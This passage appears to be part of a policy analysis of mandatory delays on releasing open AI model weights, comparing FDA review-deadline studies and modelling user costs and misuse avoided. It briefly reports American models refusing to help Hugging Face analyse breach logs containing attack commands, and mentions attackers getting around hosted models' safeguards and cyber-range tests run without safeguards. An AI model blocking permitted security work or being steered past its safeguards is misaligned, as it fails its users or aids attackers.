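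The best evidence that the deadline caused the bunching is that the peak moved with it. Approvals of standard drugs had a peak in month 12 when the deadline was twelve months, and the peak shifted to month 10 when the deadline was cut to ten. The drop in approvals after the deadline is less clear. Many priority drugs were approved in month seven, and under the ten-month deadline the fall from month 10 to month 11 is not statistically significant.

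### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn suspected that the bunching of approvals before deadlines was hurting safety, though it would do little harm if reviewers were only releasing finished work that they would otherwise have delayed. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They originally found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new black-box warning, compared with 3% of the others.

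The FDA could not reproduce those numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before a deadline. The agency's economists published a letter describing errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's records lacked "a whole bunch" of them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures: 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

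The correction did not change the conclusion, but those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. On a simple comparison, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It would lose statistical significance if four of the 13 drugs did not belong in that group, and the two sides disputed at least four warnings.

Throckmorton's objection raises a harder problem. Only 28% of the drugs in the study counted as near-deadline approvals, far from a vast majority, so the two sides were probably counting different deadlines. The FDA can meet a deadline by sending the company a list of deficiencies, and if the company fixes them, approval comes in a later round of review. Some of the "other" drugs would therefore have had a second round, with new analysis or evidence as well as more time. If they turned out safer, the reason might be that extra round rather than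 haste in approving the near-deadline drugs.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues used more controls. It followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease each one treated, its novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year of submission. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These drugs also drew about 70% more safety alerts. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 32, calculated from its standard error.

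Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and with drugs that had taken the same number of months to approve before the law was passed. They report that both checks supported the main result. The comparison with earlier drugs is especially useful because a drug approved in the 12th month of review in 1985 had no deadline. If difficult drugs tend to take about a year, that comparison should remove much of the bias. It cannot account for everything else that changed in medicine between the two periods.

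The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected again in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added those variables, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. They were defending their own agency's work, but a result that depends on a few dozen drugs is vulnerable to this kind of reanalysis.

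Later evidence from a different team favours Carpenter. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, and found 123 such events affecting 71 drugs. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events that other drugs had (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). Some of the same drugs appear in Carpenter's data, so this is only partly an independent test.

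Downing and colleagues also found that drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. This is probably because reviewers finish quickly when an application has few problems. That bias makes raw review times hard to interpret. It could also explain part of the deadline effect, because an easy drug may win approval well before its deadline while a difficult one takes all the time available.

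Drugs approved near the deadline probably had more safety problems, but it is uncertain how large the effect was and how much of it was due to haste. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines harm the last stage of review most. The FDA usually settles a drug's label at the end, and in a 2003 survey by government inspectors, agency staff complained of a rush to finish labels and too little time to consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. If hurried labels are the main problem, some later warnings corrected poor instructions for drugs the FDA would have approved anyway.

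Warnings and withdrawals are also poor measures of how many people were hurt. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each withdrawal was associated with 29,741 additional reports of deaths, but they call this figure only suggestive. It is hard to reconcile with the 3,252 reported deaths that Philipson and colleagues counted for nine withdrawn drugs combined.

Review speed and deadline pressure are therefore separate questions, and the evidence for an effect is stronger for deadline pressure. Moving a deadline from month 10 to month 12 may not help much, because reviewers could still rush at the end. The deadline studies also do not estimate what reviewers would catch during a fixed minimum wait, since a minimum wait does not require anyone to finish by a set date.

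### The priority vouchers of 2025–2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by 12 November 2026. Several reached the market at least eight months sooner as a result.

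Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme and that new applications were not advancing. The US health department disputes the report and says the pilot programme is ongoing. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the programme, left in May, although it has approved five drugs that already held them and is still reviewing nine others.

It is too early to know whether the faster reviews missed anything, because none of the 12 approvals can be more than 18 months old. The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years in Downing and colleagues' sample. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, found an average of 4.0 years to the first serious safety event.

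Even a complete record of these 12 drugs would be weak evidence. *How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study of withdrawals, cites an American withdrawal rate of 2.9%. At that rate, there is a 70% chance that none of the 12 will ever be withdrawn for safety reasons. If faster review tripled the rate, the chance would still be 34%.

The drugs are also an unusual mix, which makes it hard to generalize from them. They include a higher dose of semaglutide, which doctors already knew well, and the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. Critics questioned whether companies had received vouchers for meeting President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. The reviews also involved more work than the promised one or two months suggests, because companies could submit parts of an application early and reviewers could start reading before the rest arrived. One of the 12 drugs, for pancreatic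 cancer, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs normally do under existing procedures, so the voucher may have made little difference to its timing.

### What a study of AI releases would need

A similar study of AI would need many comparable releases. If 3% of models caused a serious incident after a long review and 6% did after a short one, researchers would need about 750 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5% and 15%, as in the corrected drug study, they would still need about 140 in each. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, lists the small number of models as an advantage for regulators, but it also makes it much harder to measure whether the regulation works. Adding hundreds of modified versions of the same model would not solve the problem, because a fault in the original is likely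 to appear in many of them.

Researchers would also need to know when each review began and ended, and what material the reviewers had. The FDA has submission and approval dates for every new drug. For most AI models, the public knows little beyond the announcement date, and no models are known to have been released under a fixed wait, so researchers can't compare such releases with the rest.

The harms are even harder to record. A doctor who reports a drug reaction can usually name the drug, and sales figures show roughly how many people took it. The victim of an AI-written scam seldom knows which model the scammer used. Download counts are a poor substitute for sales figures, because one copy may serve thousands of users or none. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives related reasons why drug-style approval fits advanced AI badly: the product is hard to define, its harms are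 deeply uncertain and may spread, and many actors contribute to what a model does. If someone adds tools to a downloaded model and uses it in an attack, it may be unclear whether a longer review of the original model could have helped.

A government that introduced a delay could make future studies much easier by recording when each review started, when testers found each serious fault and what the developer did about it. Faults are likely to be far more common than disasters, so fewer releases could provide useful evidence. Olson could look for a 12% change among only 310 drugs because the average drug had more than 300 serious reports. The regulator could also randomly assign models to 30 or 60 days of review, so that the difficult models did not all get the longer review. Forty releases might then be enough to show whether testers find much in the second month, although far more would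 be needed to show how many serious incidents the extra month prevents.

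## What users lose while weights are held back

While people wait for a new model's weights, they can still use every open-weight model already published, and they can pay for hosted services. C(t), the cost of the delay, is therefore the benefit the new weights would have added beyond each user's best alternative. This added benefit is usually far less than the model's total value.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. Suppose DeepSeek has to hold back the weights of its next model for a month, and three programmers each use AI for 100 hours that month. The first uses the American model because they find the current DeepSeek model too weak, and would have switched to the new one at once, so the delay costs them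 about $950. The second already uses the current DeepSeek model and loses only the improvements in the new one. The third would not have switched for a year and loses nothing that month.

For any one kind of use, let *n* be the number of people who would be using the new weights on a given day, *v* the value each would get from them, and *a* the value each gets from the best alternative. The loss for that day is

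**b = n × (v − a)**

and C(t) adds up *b* over every kind of use and every day of benefit that the delay takes away.

### What open models save their users

Few studies estimate the monetary value of open weights. Özcan and colleagues had to infer possible benefits from related work, such as an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. That figure covers openness across all of science, so it is of little use for estimating what users lose when one model's weights are delayed by a month.

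*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated how much users would save by switching from closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to open ones. It used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models of both kinds. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers bill, although open models were far cheaper and scored about 90% as well on a leading science benchmark. For each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue identified closed models that some open model beat on both price and benchmark score, then calculated what users would have paid if they had all switched. Spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of 71%. Applying the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for such services gave savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

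The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved but didn't, and a delay cannot take away savings that nobody is making. The daily average of $68 million is therefore not the cost of a day's delay. Some users may also have had good reasons not to switch. MIT Sloan points out that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which can be significant.

Nagle and Yue also ran the comparison in reverse, which is much closer to C(t). They imagined that open models did not exist and that each of their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year, or $1.0–3.4 million a day. At that rate, a month without any open models would have cost $29–101 million in higher bills. Delaying one new model for a month would have cost less, because all the older ones would still have been available.

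Users probably have more to lose from release delays now than they used to. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, reports that Chinese open-weight models' share of the tokens US firms use on OpenRouter rose from under 10% at the start of 2025 to over 60% in July 2026. The shift may be smaller elsewhere, because OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy AI cut the cost of running its models by 90% when it moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek.

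But the biggest savings come from open models that aren't the most capable. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less, and Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* identifies it as the model Lindy chose. An industry letter posted by Microsoft (2026) similarly argues for open weights on the grounds that organisations can reserve frontier models for the hardest problems and run efficient ones for the rest. A rule that delayed only the most capable models would preserve much of this saving.

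Users who run a model themselves also have costs that don't appear on a price list. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which studies the economics of finding software flaws, notes that users of open weights spend money on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking instead of a provider's fees. A cheap model that reports many nonexistent flaws may cost more overall because someone has to check each report. A fair comparison uses the total cost of getting work of the same quality.

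Some of what users lose during a delay goes to the providers of closed models. Closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in the summer of 2025, compared with $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition among the companies that host open models. If they are right, much of the extra money users pay during a delay becomes profit for closed providers. Philipson and colleagues counted drug companies' profits as a benefit of faster review, and an analyst who follows their approach should subtract the closed providers' extra profits from C(t).

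### Privacy, adaptation and research

Some users cannot send their data to an outside company. A firm that must keep its source code on its own machines, for example, cannot use hosted access to the new model, so its best alternative is an older open model. A user's loss from a delay is at most the cost of the cheapest acceptable workaround. If a private service costing $50,000 a month would meet every need a hospital group has for the new weights, a month's delay costs the group at most $50,000.

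Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, needed local control of a model when it investigated a breach of its systems in 2026. It first tried American models, but they blocked parts of the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Foundation Capital. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own infrastructure. Local control was clearly valuable here, but the model was already public. If its successor had been under a 30-day delay, Hugging Face would have missed only the successor's improvements.

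Open weights also let outsiders adapt a model. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a closed provider will build a limited number of harnesses, the software that fits a model to a task, while anyone can build one for an open model. This probably overstates the difference, since outside firms build products on hosted models too. Hosted models are a weaker substitute for fine-tuning the weights, although a developer can practise on an older model and repeat the work once the new weights are released.

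Researchers have a stronger claim to need the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models generally don't give scientists enough information to compare models reliably. It also describes a partial remedy, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which lets researchers examine the internal states of widely used open models without having to run the models themselves. A developer could lend such a facility its new weights during the wait. Otherwise, the loss depends on how many projects need the new model and what their teams do in the meantime. If 50 teams each had to postpone a project for a month and got half as much done on something else, they would lose 25 team-months of research in total.

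### Turning a health use into life-years

A health use enters C(t) through three numbers:

**life-years lost = patients affected × deaths prevented per patient × years gained per death prevented**

Suppose rural clinics without reliable internet use an open model to read chest X-rays for 10,000 patients a month. Suppose also that in 2 of every 1,000 patients, the new model would catch a dangerous disease that the old one misses, and that treatment would save a quarter of those patients. A month with the new model would then save 5 lives. If each person saved lives another 20 years, that is 100 years of life, worth $10 million at $100,000 per life-year.

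This assumes that every clinic would have started using the new weights on the first day. If only a tenth of them would have, and the delay doesn't change when the others start, the loss is 10 life-years. But slow adoption doesn't always reduce the loss. A clinic loses nothing if it spends the wait buying hardware it needs first, but if it can't begin testing until it has the weights, it will start a month late, even if testing takes a year.

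The effect size has to be measured against what the clinics already use. A better benchmark score isn't enough, because staff may ignore the model's advice or already catch the same cases. The effect could be negative if the new model produces more false alarms that lead to dangerous procedures.

Claims about lives lost to AI delays often lack patient numbers and death rates. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease. It lists reading scans, flagging rare diseases and discovering drugs among the possible benefits, but gives no number of patients or death rate for any of them. The article compares the danger to the delay of beta-blockers. Estimates of the harm from that delay varied widely, even though analysts had a named drug, a group of patients and a clinical trial. Without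 such details, nobody can tell even roughly how many life-years the claim about AI involves.

It is also unclear how much open-model use involves health. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) classified a sample of requests on OpenRouter and found that roleplay, such as interactive stories and games, made up about 52% of open-model tokens, and programming another 15–20%. Entertainment has value, but it doesn't add life-years. However, OpenRouter's data don't cover models that people run on their own machines, which is probably how a hospital worried about privacy would run them.

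### Lost days and shifted benefits

C(t) depends most on whether a delay removes days of benefit or only moves them. Suppose a model's weights are worth $10 million a day at first, and that this value halves every 120 days as better models appear. Without a delay, the total is

**$10 million × 120 / ln 2 = $1,731 million**

If the better models arrive on the same dates whatever happens to this one, a 30-day delay removes the first and most valuable 30 days:

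**C(30) = $1,731 million × (1 − 2^(−30/120)) ≈ $275 million**

If the delay instead moves the whole stream of benefits 30 days later, including its end, users lose only the discount, as in the formula for delayed drug sales. At 5% a year, that is

**C(30) = $1,731 million × (1 − 1.05^(−30/365)) ≈ $7 million**

The first answer is about 40 times the second. If users lose 90% of the benefit for those days and the other 10% shifts, the cost is still about $249 million.

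If a benefit doesn't depend on the model being new, a delay shifts it to a later date. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, notes that researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely, which lets them repeat old studies after a hosted model has disappeared. An archive that starts a month late will serve almost as well over the following decade. So will a late translation of a collection of historical letters, if people will read it for many years.

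If a law delays every developer's weights, the cost to users is closer to the lost-days case than to the shifted case. Suppose a better open model is ready every 90 days, and each is worth $10 million a day more than the last. If every model has to wait 30 days, each still spends 90 days as the best one available, so this may look like the shifted case. But users have to work with its predecessor for 30 days after each model is ready, which costs them $300 million. The next model doesn't make up the loss, because it is also 30 days late.

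### How quickly better models arrive

Leading open-weight models have been overtaken within months. The table shows each one that took the lead between May 2025 and April 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score.

| Leading open model | Released | Score | Gain over previous leader | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | 142.19 | – | 58 |
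| Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | 145.81 | 3.62 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.46 | 0.65 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | 1.76 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 3.38 | – |

The four replaced models led for 82 days on average. Another model, GLM-5.1, scored 149.94 on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's data don't show whether its weights were public, but if they were, it led for 13 days. The scores are uncertain by several points, so some of these changes in the lead may not reflect real improvements.

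The gains are also modest. Epoch AI describes a gap of 8 points as similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and each new leader in the table gained less than 4 points. In 2026, closed models had reached the same level about four months earlier on average. Users who could accept a hosted service would rarely have lost access to a new level of capability, though they might have paid more.

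Users move to new open models quickly, but they don't all leave the old ones. Aubakirova and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models handled over half of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024, while no single model exceeded 25% a year later. New models often gained a significant share within weeks, and the growth in open-model use lasted beyond them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions being used side by side. It suggests that firms may keep a version once it has passed their tests, though a snapshot of demand can't prove this.

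Firms that rarely change models may lose as much on average as those that change often. If a firm chooses a model once a year, a 30-day delay has about a 1 in 12 chance of covering that choice. If it does, the firm may adopt the older model and keep it for a full year. Averaged over many such firms, the loss is still about 30 days of the new model's extra value. Only those that would never have adopted the new model lose nothing, and there may be many of them among people who run their own models. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) monitored internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using models on one's own hardware. From October 2025, a 2024 version of the program was consistently among the three most common. Exposed servers are probably less well maintained than others, but their owners seem unlikely to install new weights in the first month.

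Models last longer in science. Trišović counted the papers that used each of 62 language models as part of their methods. Use peaked four years after release for models from 2019, but after 18 months for those from 2023. The period during which use stayed above half its peak shortened by 23% with each later year of release, and recent models remained relevant for one or two years. Release year predicted this lifespan better than a model's size, design or openness did. That fits the lost-days case, in which competitors' releases end a model's useful life, but Trišović did not directly observe why researchers stopped using each model.

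Halving every 120 days is therefore plausible for commercial use but probably too fast for science. How much the rate matters depends on what the analyst knows. The table shows how much users lose from a 30-day delay in the lost-days case.

| Value halves every | If the first day is worth $10 million | If the total value is $1,731 million |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $254 million | $507 million |
| 120 days | $275 million | $275 million |
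| 365 days | $292 million | $96 million |

If an analyst has a good estimate of what the weights are worth at first, an error in how fast that value declines hardly changes the estimate of what users lose during a short delay. An analyst who starts from the model's lifetime value needs a much better estimate of the rate of decline.

For most uses, the lost-days case is much closer to the truth. But the figure of $10 million a day is only an illustration, well above the $1.0–3.4 million a day that Nagle and Yue's reverse test gave for all open models combined in 2025. That test left out privacy, fine-tuning and research, and open models have become much more popular since. Still, an analyst who uses $10 million for one model should be able to say who would get that benefit and why existing models could not provide it.

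### Whether developers would invest less

A delay may also lead developers to build or publish fewer models, much as Peltzman argued that the 1962 law kept some drugs from being developed. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, made a similar argument in a June 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Developers spend enormous sums on training and recover much of that money in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

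If revenue halves every 120 days and rivals keep to their schedules, a one-week delay would cost a developer 4% of a model's total revenue, and a 30-day delay would cost 16%. With the 30-day delay, a model that would have earned 10% more than it cost would lose money. Ball gives no figure in the quoted passage for the share of costs that companies recover in those months, so outsiders cannot check how close they are to losing money.

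Ball also had a stake in the question. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from the same month, shows that he had already announced he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team, though he would stay free to publish his own views. OpenAI earns money from hosted models, and the government had just asked it to restrict the launch of one. That is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, even though his argument may still be right.

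The argument applies much less directly to weights that a developer gives away. Once the weights are public, any company can host the model and compete with the developer. If a rule delays the weights but allows hosted access, the developer is the only seller during the wait and may earn more. A 30-day rule would have given Moonshot another 19 days without competing hosts for Kimi K3.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated that the immediate benefits to developers of publishing weights cover less than half of the costs. In their model, the rest of the return comes later, because developers learn from the people who adapt their models and use those lessons to improve the next one. A delay would leave less time for that learning before the next model's training begins. However, Jamison and Yu only inferred how large the later return must be to explain why companies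 publish weights at all, and they describe their estimates as preliminary.

The effect on returns also depends on whether the rule covers a developer's rivals. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released an open model on the 15th, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on the 19th. If a 30-day wait had applied to only one of them, its weights would have come out after users had begun to settle on the others. A rule that covered all three would have kept them in the same order and hurt each company's returns much less, although users would still have waited 30 days longer.

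The most expensive response would be for a developer to stop publishing weights. Ball described the economics of open models in the interview as "pretty rough" and expected them to get worse before they improved, so even a small extra burden might matter to some companies. In the example above, a 5% chance that the developer never publishes raises the expected cost of a 30-day delay from $275 million to about $348 million, and a 19% chance doubles it. The effect is larger if the delay would otherwise only postpone the benefits, with the same 5% chance raising the cost from $7 million to about $93 million. There is no good estimate of this probability, and it may differ widely between a company that sells hosted models and one that relies on open weights to find customers abroad.

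## Whose misuse a delay postpones

M(t) covers the ordinary misuse that would have happened during the wait if the weights had been public. Attackers have alternatives, so a delay prevents only the harm that the new weights would have added. For example, if a gang of scammers makes $100,000 a month with an older open model and would make $110,000 with a new one, holding back the new weights for a month saves the gang's victims $10,000.

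Kapoor and colleagues made the general version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. An analyst would first work out what attackers could do without the model and how well existing defences would cope. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on misuse and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

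The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights can also shrink during the delay. A rival may publish comparable weights, or an attacker may steal a model or buy access to a hosted one through an intermediary. Once an attacker has an adequate substitute, the delay no longer prevents that attacker's misuse.

### Three groups and their substitutes

Commey divides the people who might use a dangerous model into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to seek out substitutes. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get, so publishing weights mainly increases how many of them can act. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer software maintainers who would use the model to find and fix flaws.

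If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders each get a substitute at a random time. Commey assumes a constant rate λ, which makes the average wait 1/λ. The illustrative baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rates for different routes to a substitute add up. For example, if theft would take an attacker two years on average (λ = 0.5) and buying access would take one year (λ = 1), the combined rate is 1.5 and the average wait is eight months.

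Commey then measures how much access each group gets under withholding. A person who finds a substitute after *T* years and keeps it for good has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. Averaging over the possible values of *T* gives

**A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))**

At Commey's baseline discount rate of 35% a year, this is 2.09 discounted years for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for someone who has access from the start. *A* always rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Here their advantage is about 67 discounted days. A different discount rate would change the size of this advantage, but the attackers would still have it.

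This result does not show that the developer should publish. Even if attackers are ahead of defenders when the weights are withheld, they may still have to wait a year for something they could otherwise have downloaded immediately.

Commey also calculates how much capability immediate release would add by a given date. If a model's usefulness to a group is *q*, and the chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), then release adds

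**q × e^(−λt)**

The table applies this one year after release. The first and last rows are Commey's examples. The middle row repeats the last row's example but makes the model equally useful to both groups.

| Attackers' λ and q | Defenders' λ and q | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

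Release adds more for whichever side, attackers or defenders, finds substitutes more slowly. But if a model is much more useful for attack than for defence, release can add more for attackers even when they find substitutes faster. Opportunistic attackers hardly look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full value of *q*.

The model treats each group's search for substitutes as independent, which is a weakness because attackers and defenders can download comparable weights on the same day if a rival publishes them. Attackers find substitutes faster overall only if they do better through other routes, such as theft or getting around a hosted model's safeguards. The dates of rivals' releases are easy to observe, but we can't tell from them which group finds substitutes faster.

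### When release beats permanent control

Withholding a model achieves less against sophisticated attackers the sooner they find substitutes. In a simplified version of Commey's model, where harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability, the advantage of immediate release over permanent control is

**Ψ(λ) = Ψ(0) + K × λ/(λ + ρ)**

Here λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, Ψ(0) is the advantage of release if they never find one, and *K* is the discounted harm they would do with access from the first day. Suppose *K* is $100 million and release would be $80 million worse than control if they never found a substitute. Release breaks even when λ/(λ + ρ) is 0.8. If the discount rate ρ is 35%, λ is then 1.4 a year, so release is better if sophisticated attackers need less than about 8.6 months on average to find a substitute.

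There may be no such threshold. If release started out $120 million worse than control, it would still be $20 million worse even if every sophisticated attacker found a substitute on the first day. Opportunistic misuse or an irreversible loss could be large enough to produce this result. Release could also be so valuable to everyone else that it is better than control no matter how long attackers take to find a substitute.

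The discount rate matters here too. Commey's 35% is far above the 3–9% used in the drug studies. At a rate of 5%, with the example's dollar amounts unchanged, release would be better whenever attackers needed less than five years on average.

*Cybersecurity & Tech*, a Lawfare column, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". If that is right, it is a good argument against relying on permanent control, but a weaker one against a 30-day delay, which is only meant to hold attackers back for that long.

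### Calculating M(t)

Commey's rates can be adapted to a short delay. For each group of attackers, let *m* be the extra harm per day that the group would do with the new weights, compared with the tools it already has. The delay prevents that harm on a given day only if the group still has no substitute. Adding up the days of the wait, and then the groups, gives

**M(t) = Σ m × (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ**

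with λ now measured per day. The part after *m* is the average number of days of access that the delay takes away:

| Average time to find a substitute | Days of access lost in a 30-day delay | Days of access lost in a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Already has one | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 19 | 29 |
| 82 days | 25 | 55 |
| Two years | 29 | 85 |
| Never finds one | 30 | 90 |

(The 82 days is the average time that recent open models stayed in the lead.)

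The effect of a 30-day delay depends little on whether attackers would need 82 days or two years to find a substitute, and much more on how many already have one when the delay begins. Some attackers may not even search if they know when the weights will be released. In Commey's model, attackers' effort depends on how valuable access is, and getting an AI model a few weeks early is worth much less than getting one that would otherwise stay private.

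Suppose the new weights would let opportunistic and sophisticated attackers each do an extra $1 million of harm a day as a group. The opportunistic attackers have no substitute for the weights. Half of the sophisticated group's harm would come from attackers who already have a substitute, and the rest from attackers who need 30 days on average to get one. M(30) is then $30 million plus about $9 million, or $39 million, and M(90) is $90 million plus $14 million, or $104 million. Opportunistic attackers account for about three-quarters of the first total and 86% of the second. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the harm from people whom only public release would enable, so the largest part of M(t) may also be the least certain.

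The example assumes that attackers would start using the new weights on the first day. Many would probably start later, as ordinary users do, and the estimate should include only those who would have started during the delay.

A delay may also postpone misuse rather than prevent it. If email providers need to see three months of scams written with a new model before their filters can catch them, a delay only makes those three months start later. But if the filters improve on a schedule that doesn't depend on the release, or a better model replaces this one on a fixed date, the delay prevents some days of misuse. An analyst who counts users' benefits as lost but attackers' misuse as only postponed needs a reason to treat them differently.

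Defenders' lost use of the model belongs in C(t), along with the other benefits that users lose. Subtracting it from M(t) as well would count it twice.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best measurements of possible substitutes concern cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

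AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

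The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model's cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from four months earlier, although its overall capabilities were closer to those of one from six months earlier.

Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the models did not get equally far. AISI made a fairer comparison using short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed. The figures exclude an attacker's labour and the cost of getting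 into a target's network.

Later measurements are broadly similar:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The gap appears to run up to October. Counting to GLM-5.3's release in August would make it about two months shorter.
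- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, found that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. Moonshot launched it in October and published the weights in November, so the gap was about four months to the launch and five to the weights.

The gap may not be narrowing in other fields. Epoch AI had estimated the average gap in general capability at three months, but its estimate for 2026 was four months.

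Even if the gap between open and closed models stays stable, attackers can download increasingly capable models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two closed OpenAI models, tested without their cyber safeguards, solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The first open model to match them could enable much more misuse than one that only matches existing open models.

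### Why the gap is not an attacker's waiting time

The formula for M(t) uses the average of attackers' waits. An attacker's wait starts when the developer has to hold back its weights and ends when that attacker gets something good enough for a particular crime. This differs from the gap between open and closed models, which is the time from a closed model's release to the release of a comparable open one.

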